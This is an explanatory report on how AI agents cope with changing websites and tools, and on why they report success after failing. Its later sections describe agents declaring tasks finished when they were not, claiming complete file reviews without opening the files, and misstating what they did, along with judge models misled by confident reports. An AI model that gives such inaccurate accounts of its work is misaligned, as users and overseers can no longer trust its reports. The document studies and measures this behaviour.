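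When a task required agents to abandon a blocked path and try another, failed runs were longer than successful ones for five of the six agents, and by 2.4 steps on average across all six. Gemini 3 Flash took 16.9 steps when it failed and 11.7 when it succeeded. Yin and colleagues think the extra steps were failed attempts to recover, but the failed tasks may instead have been harder and needed more steps. Agents rarely failed because they ran out of steps. The limit of 40 actions ended fewer than 1% of all runs, and when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 more steps and time on 36 failed runs that had reached the limit, 28 failed again.

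Other runs failed because the agent stopped too early. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, but the server recorded nothing and sent back a forged success response. The agent declared the task finished at step 5 without opening the order to check its status. On the normal site, it had completed the same task within the same limits.

A forged response of this kind appeared in 504 of the six agents' 3,114 runs on altered sites, and 70% of those 504 runs failed. An agent could recover by checking the stored record and resubmitting the change if it was missing, because the server began to work properly after a set number of requests. The agents' instructions already required them to verify that a task was complete before reporting it, but they may have taken the success message as verification. The section "Why do agents report success when they have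 failed?" covers this problem more broadly.

### When the clock keeps running

Checking everything again takes time, and the environment can change further while the agent thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates this on a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. The simulated clock runs while the model generates text, and messages and other events arrive whether or not the agent is ready.

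One task, which tests adaptability, asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend and to update the calendar if she replies with a different time. Another, which tests timing, asks the agent to message some colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The harness notifies the agent of important events before its next step, so they are easier to notice than in STT-Arena.

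The table compares these scores with those on execution tasks, which require a long series of changes but no response to new events. GPT-5 appears at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Execution (%) | Adaptability (%) | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
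| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at adapting to events but worse at meeting deadlines. To test whether slow responses caused the missed deadlines, Froger and colleagues reran the timed tasks as if the models' responses took no time. The score for GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of these tasks, but it had responded too slowly to complete them on time.

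Even with instant responses, GPT-5 failed about two-thirds of the timed tasks. Some required several actions at nearly the same moment, which the harness couldn't perform. Extended thinking improved Claude's adaptability without lowering its timing score, perhaps because it wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps. These models are from 2025, and faster ones should meet the deadlines more easily.

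Froger and colleagues suggest using quick, shallow reasoning for routine steps and saving longer reasoning for difficult ones. The agent would then need to recognise which steps are difficult. With the forged return, a success message made a step that needed checking look routine.

### Are the changes too artificial?

Researchers design these changes to cause trouble, so agents might cope better with ordinary ones. This objection is strongest for STT-Arena, because a language model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the software, the tasks and the changes, although three people reviewed the results. The benchmark also includes only changes that defeat the original plan, whereas in ordinary use a price or a delivery time may change without affecting the task.

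Yin and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by requiring every alteration to resemble a real kind of failure, leave some sign that the agent could detect, and allow a competent user to finish the task. They also had people attempt 140 of the tasks, and found that the alterations made the tasks harder for people too, but less so than for agents. On their first attempts, people passed 76.4% on the normal sites and 66.4% on the altered ones, a drop of 10 points, compared with an average drop of 22.9 points for the agents. People's drop shrank to 5.7 points on a second attempt, but the first attempt is the fairer comparison because the agents had no chance to practise.

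The benchmark's average still depends on which alterations it contains. Forged success, where a server repeatedly reports success without saving anything, is probably rarer in practice than one run in six. When Yin and colleagues removed the three most common kinds of alteration, including forged success, the agents' pass rates still fell by 10 to 19 points. The drop therefore isn't due only to forged success, although the common alterations make it larger.

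The tests are easier than real work in some ways. Yin and colleagues made sure that a competent user could recover from every change, but a real change may make the task impossible to finish. Zhu and colleagues left out cascading failures, in which a silent error in one tool causes errors in others.

Users should also expect smaller drops than those in these experiments, because most tasks in ordinary use may go undisturbed. If one task in 20 ran into a change like those on Yin and colleagues' websites, the agents' average pass rate would fall by about 1.1 points. A company can't make that calculation for its own software without knowing how often such changes occur, and in these benchmarks that frequency is chosen, not measured.

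## What happens when a website or tool no longer works as the agent learned?

Software also changes between tasks. When it does, looking at the page again helps less, because the outdated details are in what the agent has learned.

### How agents come to depend on old details

Some habits come from training. If a model learns to shop from recordings of a single site where the search box is always at the top, it may learn to click near the top of the page instead of looking for a search box, since both habits work equally well on that site.

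Stored procedures can depend on much smaller details. Many harnesses save a successful series of actions as a short program, usually called a skill, which the agent can run again with one call. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes skills that refer to buttons and fields by numbers that the browser software assigns as it runs. If the page updates after the skill's first click, the next number may belong to a different element or to none. The skill then returns an error, fails silently or clicks the wrong thing. An agent that chooses each action from the current page doesn't have this problem, but it needs a model call at every step, which skills are meant to avoid.

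Outside the browser, an agent usually calls a tool by writing its name and a set of named inputs. If a developer renames an input, calls that the agent remembers stop working. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that memory systems rarely track tool versions, so they accumulate more and more invalid records. (Lessons that were wrong from the start are a separate problem, which "Do agents that learn from experience carry their mistakes forward?" covers.)

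### The same tasks on six versions of a website

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, modelled on different eras of web design, to measure how much a redesign hurts agents' performance. Some old pages have the search box at the bottom, while some modern ones use icons for search and show pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals and the content stay the same, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the interface. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

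The agents ran on small open-weight models and did far worse. When Qwen3-VL-8B read the page's code, it completed 20.4% to 27.8% of the tasks, depending on the site's version. When it instead saw screenshots with the page elements labeled, it completed 2.6% on the oldest version and 21.4% on the version where it did best. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance changes more between versions than its code does.

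The evidence against screenshots is uneven, though. Gemma-3-12B's scores varied by 7.4 percentage points with labelled screenshots and 7.2 with the page's code. Scores varied little with plain screenshots, but Qwen3-VL-8B completed only 0.6% of the tasks with them, so its score could hardly fall. Agents that use plain screenshots also have to click by screen coordinates, which *WALT* (2025) notes can be more fragile when a layout changes.

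Training on one version had a clearer effect. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen3-4B on a stronger model's successful runs and tested it on all six versions, giving it a text outline of each page. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Versions used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
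| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

After training on version 1 of the site, the model scored one point higher on that version but nine points lower on version 5. The untrained model did about as well on version 5 as on versions 2 and 3, so version 5's difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. The training seems to have replaced some of the model's general ability with habits that suited the old site.

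The model trained on five versions did well even on the sixth, which it had never seen. Variety probably helped, but this model also had about five times as many examples, and Ishmam and Marino found that scores rose steadily with the number of examples. Quantity can't explain why training on version 1 was worse than no training on version 5, however. ("What makes self-correction more reliable?" discusses the training method.)

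Llama-3.1-8B completed at most 1% of the tasks before training, so it had little ability to lose, and training on version 1 improved its results on every version. It then completed 18.1% of the tasks on version 1 and 7.1% on version 5, but 17.8% on version 4, so the loss doesn't always grow with the age gap between designs.

### When a click no longer does what it used to

A redesign can also change how a site responds to the user. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten websites built for the study, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. The models attempted 149 tasks on the normal sites and under six kinds of disturbance. Scores are the percentage of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field, so an agent can earn credit without finishing the task.

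| Disturbance | Checkpoints passed, average (%) | Steps, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 62 |
| Decoy elements and altered page code | 50 | 64 |
| Resized, rotated and shifted elements | 46 | 64 |
| Actions that fail at random | 46 | 67 |
| Pop-up windows | 43 | 73 |
| Double click required, with a notice | 31 | 87 |
| Double click required, without a notice | 26 | 91 |

In the last two conditions, certain buttons no longer responded to a single click, and the agent had to double-click them. This lowered scores far more than changes to the site's appearance or code did. A notice on the page explaining the new rule recovered only about 5 of the 28 points lost, although it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 10. Most of the agents therefore had trouble applying the rule even when they didn't have to discover it. The computer science graduate students who tried the same tasks passed every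 checkpoint and needed an average of 7.7 steps without the notice, compared with 7.0 on the normal sites.

The agents mostly responded by trying the same thing again. On the normal sites, 58.4% of runs contained at least two identical actions in a row. When the buttons required a double click, the share rose to about 96%, and one agent repeated the same action 92 times in a run limited to 100 steps.

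Repeating an action can help when failures are random. In the random-failure condition, each action had a 35% chance of failing, so an agent would succeed within two attempts 88% of the time and within three 96% of the time. The score fell by only 8 points in this condition, even though 83.2% of runs contained a repeat. But repeating a single click achieves nothing if the button requires a double click. After one failed click, an agent can't tell whether the failure was random or the rule has changed. Three random failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so after three the agent should suspect that the rule has changed.

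The 96% figure slightly overstates the problem, because a single repeat is enough for a run to count and longer runs have more chances to include one. But if agents had repeated themselves at the same rate per step as on the normal sites, the longer runs would have raised the share to only about 72%. Some repeats may also have been attempts to double-click, though that can't explain 92 repeats in a row. In these conditions, agents claimed success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it, so many also failed to recognise that their retries hadn't worked.

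### Can the agent still use a stored procedure?

To reuse a stored procedure, an agent has to call it in the right situation, match its steps to elements on the page and carry them out. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tried to test each of these separately. Four existing methods learned procedures on one version of a site and then reused them on another version of the same site. The sites were GitLab, which hosts software projects; Magento, an online-shop system; and WordPress, where only the visual theme changed. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

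The move to a new version was meant to test whether agents still called procedures correctly. Changes to styling and page code tested matching. To test execution, a pop-up blocked the page until the agent closed it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four methods.

| Condition | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 46.4 | 35.5 |
| Altered styling and page code | 41.1 | 29.4 |
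| Pop-up blocking the page | 22.0 | 15.4 |

On this measure, execution breaks most easily, followed by calling and then matching. But the order depends on how severe the researchers made each change. A pop-up that covers the page blocks every action, including those that don't come from a stored procedure. A new version also changes the elements on the page, so it doesn't test calling alone.

A bigger problem is that failed procedures can explain little of the loss. With ASI, a method that stores procedures as Python programs, agents made about 0.10 calls per task on the new versions of the sites, and 13.5% of those calls failed. Failed calls could therefore have affected at most about 1.4% of tasks, yet success fell by 11.8 percentage points. With another method, SkillWeaver, agents made about 1.45 calls per task and only 2.0% of them failed, but success fell by 17.3 points. With both methods,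 most of the loss must have come from something else, such as the agents' ordinary step-by-step work. The scores show that agents struggle on changed sites, but they give little evidence of which part of a stored procedure breaks first.

Chen and colleagues examined Magento tasks that GPT-5 mini, using ASI, had solved on the original version but failed on the new one. One task was to find the total value of the last five completed orders. On the original version, the agent opened the order list and found the right answer in five steps. On the new version, it immediately ran a reporting step and returned an outdated figure without noticing a problem.

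In another task, altered page code turned a drop-down filter into a table heading. The agent kept sending a command to select an option, and got an error each time, until it ran out of steps. When a pop-up blocked a third task, the agent recognised that something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the pop-up. The first agent failed to detect its error, while the other two had clear signs of trouble but didn't find a fix. Of the 39 failures caused by altered code or a pop-up, 35 ended because the agent ran out of steps.

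Relearning the procedures on the new version of Magento didn't help in the conditions tested. With altered styling and code, agents completed 35.1% of tasks using new procedures and 36.8% using the old ones. With the pop-up, they completed 14.9% using new procedures and 16.7% using the old ones. Each difference is about two tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for the new version without further changes, where relearning should help most. These agents used ASI and seldom called their procedures, so replacing the procedures was unlikely to make much difference.

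Checking whether an action is possible on the current page was more useful. When the harness compared two candidate actions this way before each step, the success rate on the original versions with the pop-up rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. The rate on the new versions without a pop-up rose only from 42.8% to 43.3%.

### Changed tools outside the browser

Tools that an agent calls directly can give much clearer feedback, because a program can check whether a call has the right form. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed tools' inputs, added outdated examples to the tools' descriptions and placed similar tools beside them, without changing what the original tools did. On 200 tasks from a standard test of tool calls, Qwen3.5-9B made the right call 59.0% of the time after these changes.

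Running the same prompt again raised accuracy to 61.0%. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the available tools raised it to 62.5%. When the harness showed the model its invalid call, the specific errors and an up-to-date description of the tool, accuracy reached 79.5%.

The plain retry had little chance of working because the model ran at a setting that makes it give nearly the same answer each time. The list of tools is a fairer comparison, and specific feedback still beat it by 17 points. Specific feedback works when a mistake makes the call visibly invalid, which was true of the mistakes in all 45 cases where the changes caused the model to fail a task it had previously solved. It can't catch a well-formed call that does the wrong thing.

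In a separate test on conversational tasks, the similar tools caused most of the drop in performance, while renamed inputs and outdated examples caused less. The model could usually still use a familiar tool after its description changed, but had more trouble choosing between several tools that looked suitable.

Training affects whether a model uses the feedback it receives. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on map searches and calculations. One learned by copying successful runs, the other through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The researchers then changed some tools to return a message saying the tool was obsolete and naming a replacement. The model trained with reinforcement learning switched to the new tool, but the one that had copied successful runs tended to treat the message as a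 success, continue with its old plan and invent the missing results.

When the tools changed, the copying model's accuracy fell 45.3 points, compared with 8.5 points for the model before training. The untrained model probably had less accuracy to lose, so the gap exaggerates the harm from training. Lv and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore replies because every reply in its training examples confirmed the plan. When they added examples with unexpected replies, the drop shrank to 5.3 points, which supports this explanation.

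Both models trained with reinforcement learning did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which the tools had to run, even though the new descriptions stated the order. They handled simple format changes well, such as a tool returning a table instead of structured data.

### Procedures that survive renaming

A stored procedure can avoid some of these problems by describing an element instead of recording its hidden name. In *SCAFFOLD*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store a description such as "the search input", and a small model finds the matching element on the current page. They tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, by scrambling hidden names and other non-functional attributes each time a page loaded. SCAFFOLD's success rate fell by 2.1 percentage points, from 42.7% to 40.6%. Two rival methods, SkillWeaver and SkillRL, started lower and fell by 4.4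 and 4.0 points.

He and colleagues attribute the advantage to the descriptions and to a check after each procedure that triggers a retry if the result is wrong. But the descriptions may not account for much of it. SCAFFOLD also lost about half as many points as its rivals (1.8 against 3.8 and 3.6) when there were random delays before each action, which have nothing to do with names. The retries, or a generally stronger agent, could explain both results.

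The rivals' losses were also small, similar to the 4 or 5 points that agents lost in StressWeb and SkillShift-Bench when page code was altered. Changes to hidden names are therefore a fairly minor problem for agents that can look at the current page. Agents have much more trouble when a click does something different or the order of the steps changes, and describing elements by their meaning does little to help.

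SCAFFOLD's results on unfamiliar websites show a similar limit. After training only on LandWatch, which lists land for sale, the agent completed 47% of tasks on Ticketmaster. On both sites, users search, filter the results, select one and confirm. After training only on GitHub, whose pages for tracking software problems work differently, the agent completed at most 31% of tasks on any of the other sites.

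A harness could check stored procedures for outdated details before the agent uses them, but it would have to ignore harmless changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests for missed problems and false alarms, using changes such as moved web addresses and new login methods alongside edits that leave the procedure working. A purchase button that now requires a double click should trigger a repair even if it looks the same, but a search box that gets a new hidden name shouldn't if the procedure finds the box by its description.

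## Why do agents report success when they have failed?

An agent usually keeps working until it declares the task done. If it is wrong, it loses its remaining chances to find and fix its errors, and the user has little reason to look for them.

Some agents declare success almost every time, whether or not they have completed the task. On the altered websites described earlier, four of the six agents tested by Yin and colleagues ended 99% to 100% of their runs by declaring the task complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared success in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those, respectively, had also failed. Forged success messages misled some of these agents, but agents also falsely report success when the software works normally.

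### How often failures end in a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) counts a run as a false success if the agent says it has completed the task but the software's final state shows that it hasn't. The study used 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, in which eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, dealt with simulated customers. The benchmark's check of the final state marked 1,730 of the conversations as failures.

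Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for certain phrases. A run counted as a false success if the agent said a refund had gone through, and as an honest failure if the agent admitted it couldn't finish or transferred the task to a human. This method agreed with manual labels on 91.5% of the 200 runs labeled by hand.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline setting and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. Advani suggests this is because the simulated customer in telecom can also check the result, so if the agent wrongly says the problem is fixed, the customer may correct it. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the records. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is the only setting of its kind in the study, had just 15 false successes and may differ in other ways.

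These percentages are shares of failed runs. As with a passed check, the chance that a claim of success is false also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Agents completed 78% of the retail tasks and claimed success in 48% of their failures. If they also claimed success every time they completed a task, about 12% of their claims were false. If they had completed only 10% of the tasks and claimed success at the same rates, about 81% of their claims would have been false.

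Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, where agents write "success" or "fail" directly to a database, so the wording of a closing message can't affect the count. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which agents recorded a status, they recorded "success" in 75.8%. These runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o. False success was most common on the easiest tasks. On those tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had called the software 23 times on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. The agents that claimed success may have stopped too soon because the task looked simple.

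In customer service, the share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter, a reasoning model, often concluded that an action must have worked without checking. Newer models still make false claims. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, GPT-6 Astra claimed success in three of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%), which is a small sample. Claude Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8% of its failed attempts with two different harnesses. OpenAI also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in simulated coding tasks, but those flags cover much more than false success.

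### An error that the agent noticed and then forgot

An agent can report success even after it has found the error. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to approve an expense claim in one business application, enter and pay a matching bill in a second, and log the work in a third. The bill had to be dated 20 March 2026.

1. At step 124, the agent opened the new bill and saw that it was dated 19 March. It noted that the date needed changing and clicked the edit button.
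2. At step 165, it had recorded the payment. The bill now appeared as paid, with nothing owing, and the agent ticked it off its to-do list. Its running notes no longer mentioned the date.
3. At step 210, it ended the task and reported that the bill was dated 20 March.

The date in the database was still 19 March. The run earned 16 of 20 points, but the task counted as failed.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent assumed its edit had worked, and that its final summary described what it had meant to do. The agent had detected the error, located it and chosen a sensible repair, but it never reopened the bill to see whether the date had changed. The evidence at step 165 was accurate but concerned the payment. Once the wrong date was gone from its notes, the agent also had less reason to check again.

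Checking again doesn't always reveal the error. In another run, the same model had to create a company customer called Arcturus Digital in the accounting software. It mistakenly created an individual customer, Elena Vasquez, with the company's name attached. Fifty-two steps later it opened a balance report, which listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000. The agent took this as confirmation without checking the customer type. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points because the invoices and payment belonged to the wrong customer.

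### Reports that contradict the agent's own history

In the expense case, the agent needed to collect new evidence, but agents also make false claims that they could disprove from their own history. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

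The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Users would have missed real problems as a result. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review failed to report 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

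Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause these false reports. If a grader is given only the final response, an agent can earn the same reward for claiming to have read a file as for reading it, and may earn less for admitting that it didn't. They didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

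These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from real programming sessions, which are a better guide to everyday work. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support, though some of those claims were minor, such as a wrong count of files. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of user complaints involved agents misstating what they had done.

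False reports of success often follow a lot of real work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different branch (a separate line of development) from the one the user was waiting for. The tests had really passed, but they couldn't detect an upload to the wrong branch.

### Why a second model believes the report

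Advani tested a safeguard in which another model reads the transcript and judges whether the task succeeded. The five judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, often failed to tell false successes from real ones. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best combination of model and prompt scored only 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

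The judges seemed to treat confident language as evidence of success. Advani also had them compare false successes with honest failures. Every run in this comparison had failed, so a judge that went by the outcome should have rated the two groups about equally, for a score near 0.5. The scores were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges consistently rated the confident failures as more successful than the honest ones. It is easy for a judge to accept a closing message that announces a refund, but checking the claim requires searching a long transcript for the action that issued it.

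Closing messages can't be the whole explanation, because removing them raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The judges did no better on AppWorld, where agents wrote no closing message. There, they tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success. Confidence is also a poor guide. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

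A simple program that learned which words were typical of false successes caught far more of them than the judges did. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it performed much worse when it learned from airline conversations and was tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It recognises wording typical of false successes in one setting and doesn't check whether the agent did what it claimed.

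Newer models can be good judges if they check the evidence systematically. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, given records of the agents' work. With only that instruction, it caught 60% of these claims. It caught 87%, with fewer false alarms, when told to split each report into separate claims and compare each one with the records, using a list of common problems. However, a judge that has only the records to check against can't discover facts missing from them.

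### Mistaking activity for progress

Some agents run for weeks in a loop, changing something and then deciding whether the change helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested who should make that decision. In their July 2026 experiment, an agent had six rounds to edit a website so that more simulated visitors would sign up. It couldn't see the number of sign-ups for itself. Each change went live only if an evaluator accepted it. Otherwise, the site returned to its previous version.

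The table shows averages over three runs for each kind of evaluator. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help (%) | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 44 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero follows from the design, since that evaluator accepted only changes that raised sign-ups, so the other two rows are more informative. In all 54 rounds of the experiment, the agent said its change was an improvement, so its claims gave no indication of which changes worked.

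In one run, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing steps from the form and writing a clearer headline. It then added a line about the site's popularity, an email box and a customer's endorsement, all standard advice for such pages. The agent reported six improvements in a row, but each of the last three additions lowered sign-ups, and the total fell to 91.

The stronger model had the complete files, a list of what had changed, its own earlier decisions and a warning in its instructions that decorative additions can put visitors off. But nothing in the files showed how these visitors would react, so the model had to rely on what usually works. It accepted some changes that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of the changes that would have helped.

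Park and Choi then changed the goal to five requirements that anyone could check by reading the page, such as an email field and a form with exactly three steps. The same judge stopped accepting unhelpful changes, because it could now compare the page with the requirements. Half of the changes accepted on the agent's own word still achieved nothing. In that arrangement, the harness accepted any edit that came with a reason, so the agent never had to check the requirements before its change went live. The result shows that visible evidence doesn't help unless the process requires someone to look at it, not that the agent was unable to judge the page.

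The pilot was small and tested only one unnamed agent model, and the size of the effects depends on how the researchers programmed the visitors. But the reason the judge failed should apply more widely, because a transcript rarely shows how customers will respond.

### Measuring before claiming

If agents stop too early because they can claim success without checking, the harness can require a check before accepting the claim. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy, 2026) tested this in computer-aided design, where agents write code that produces a mechanical part. Under each harness setup, four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) attempted 13 parts three times each, for a total of 156 attempts. A silent failure was a valid part that the agent declared finished even though the part failed at least one requirement.

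In the simpler arrangement, the agent wrote its code once and received no feedback. In the other, the harness built each version of the part and returned its measurements, such as its volume and the position and depth of each hole. The agent didn't see the grader's targets or verdict, so it still had to compare the measurements with the request. If the agent changed its code and said it was done in the same message, the harness ignored the claim until the agent had seen the new measurements.

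| | One attempt, no feedback | Measurement before any claim |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 22 of 156 | 5 of 156 |
| Attempts declared finished (%) | 98 | 81 |
| Declared parts that were correct (%) | 64 | 96 |
| All attempts that were correct (%) | 64 | 78 |

The second arrangement added both the measurements and the rule about claims. To separate their effects, Rodrigues and colleagues ran a third version in which agents received the same measurements but could declare a part finished without seeing the measurements for their final code. This version produced 14 silent failures, compared with 5 in the second arrangement, and only 68% of the declared parts were correct, compared with 96%. The difference in silent failures could just about be due to chance, but the difference in correctness is too large. Two of the four models ran this version three months later than the main one, which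 makes the comparison less reliable.

The rule also raised the share of correct parts from 64% to 78%, although agents in both groups could see measurements. When the harness made agents look at the final measurements, they found and fixed errors that they would otherwise have delivered. This is direct evidence that agents stop correcting their work when they claim success too early.

Agents can still report success after seeing evidence of failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a hole that stopped halfway through. The measurements showed this, and the agent mentioned it in its last message, but it declared the part finished anyway. The extra checking also required about 13 times as much input text per attempt.

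Rodrigues and colleagues also tried a separate checker, with the same model acting as planner, coder and checker. This setup left only four silent failures, but agents declared just 57% of their attempts finished, and the checker held back 11 correct parts. The setup produced no more correct parts than a single attempt without feedback.

### What if there is no clear measurement?

Mechanical parts suit this rule unusually well because software can measure almost all their requirements exactly. Much office work is also easier to measure than it seems. A harness could keep the expense task open until the agent had reopened the bill after its last edit, which would have put the wrong date on the screen. In a file review, the harness can't measure whether the agent understood the code, but it can list the files the agent never opened.

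The rule helps less when it is unclear what to measure. In the accounting case, the agent measured the customer's balance and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The same problem arose even in the design study, where the description of one bracket allowed two readings of its depth. The grader used one reading and an experienced engineer used the other, and measuring the bracket couldn't show which one the user meant. That bracket accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three main arrangements. With that bracket excluded, the rule still cut silent failures from 16 to 2 of 144.

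A measurement can also be a poor substitute for the real goal. One change that raised sign-ups on Park and Choi's website was removing email verification. The stronger model rejected this change because it would bring in unverified accounts, and many site owners would agree with that decision. An agent that must improve a measurement before it can claim success may learn to improve only the measurement. Real sales or sign-up figures also arrive late and vary by chance, so an agent that relies on a single reading after each change may reject good changes and accept bad ones.

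Some tasks, such as explaining why a program failed, have no result that can be measured at the time. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that an audio component had caused a recording player to be silent, although its tests hadn't isolated that component. For such tasks, the harness could require evidence for each claim instead of a measurement of the whole task. The agent could then report that its replacement code builds but that the cause is still uncertain. The user would get a more honest report and know what remains to be checked, although the player might still be silent.

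## Do agents that learn from experience carry their mistakes forward?

An agent that blames the wrong component when a recording player makes no sound misleads one user once. But if the harness saves the wrong diagnosis as a lesson, the agent may read it again before every similar task.

### Learning without retraining

Retraining a model takes a lot of data and computing power, so many agents leave the model unchanged and learn through text instead. After an attempt, the model writes a lesson about what to do differently, and the harness stores it. Before a later task, the harness searches the stored lessons and puts any that look relevant into the model's context.

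Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built the best-known early version. One model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model turns both into a written reflection, which the agent reads before trying again. A wrong score can easily produce a wrong reflection, and the evaluators differed between tasks:

- On HotpotQA, a program compared the agent's answer with the correct one. This signal was reliable, but it required the answer key, which is the flaw that Huang and colleagues pointed out.
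- In the ALFWorld household game, the software reliably reported when a task was complete, but not when the agent had gone wrong. In one version, the harness assumed a failure if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions.
- In programming, the agent ran tests that it had written itself, a less reliable signal.

With reflections, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials. Without them, it stopped improving after six or seven trials.

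A bad reflection could do little lasting damage in this design, because the agent used it only for further attempts at the same task. Newer systems also apply lessons to other tasks, so a wrong lesson can make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

### How a mistake becomes a rule

Suppose an agent takes orders for a shop and checks stock with an inventory tool.

1. The tool times out because of 20 minutes of maintenance. The agent concludes that the tool doesn't work and checks last night's stock spreadsheet instead. The order ships.
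2. The agent stores a lesson: "The inventory tool doesn't work. Use the stock spreadsheet."
3. The next day the tool works again, but the agent reads the lesson and goes straight to the spreadsheet.
4. Most items on the spreadsheet are still in stock, so the next 20 orders ship too. When the agent reviews its records, it writes a new lesson: "The spreadsheet is the reliable source for stock levels."

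Eventually an item sells out in the morning, and the agent promises it to a customer in the afternoon.

The 20 orders are no evidence that the tool is broken, because they would have shipped just as often if it worked. The agent could only find out whether the tool works by calling it again, which the lesson discourages. A note that the tool timed out at 14:10 on 3 March would have been accurate, and the agent would have had no reason to avoid the tool the next day.

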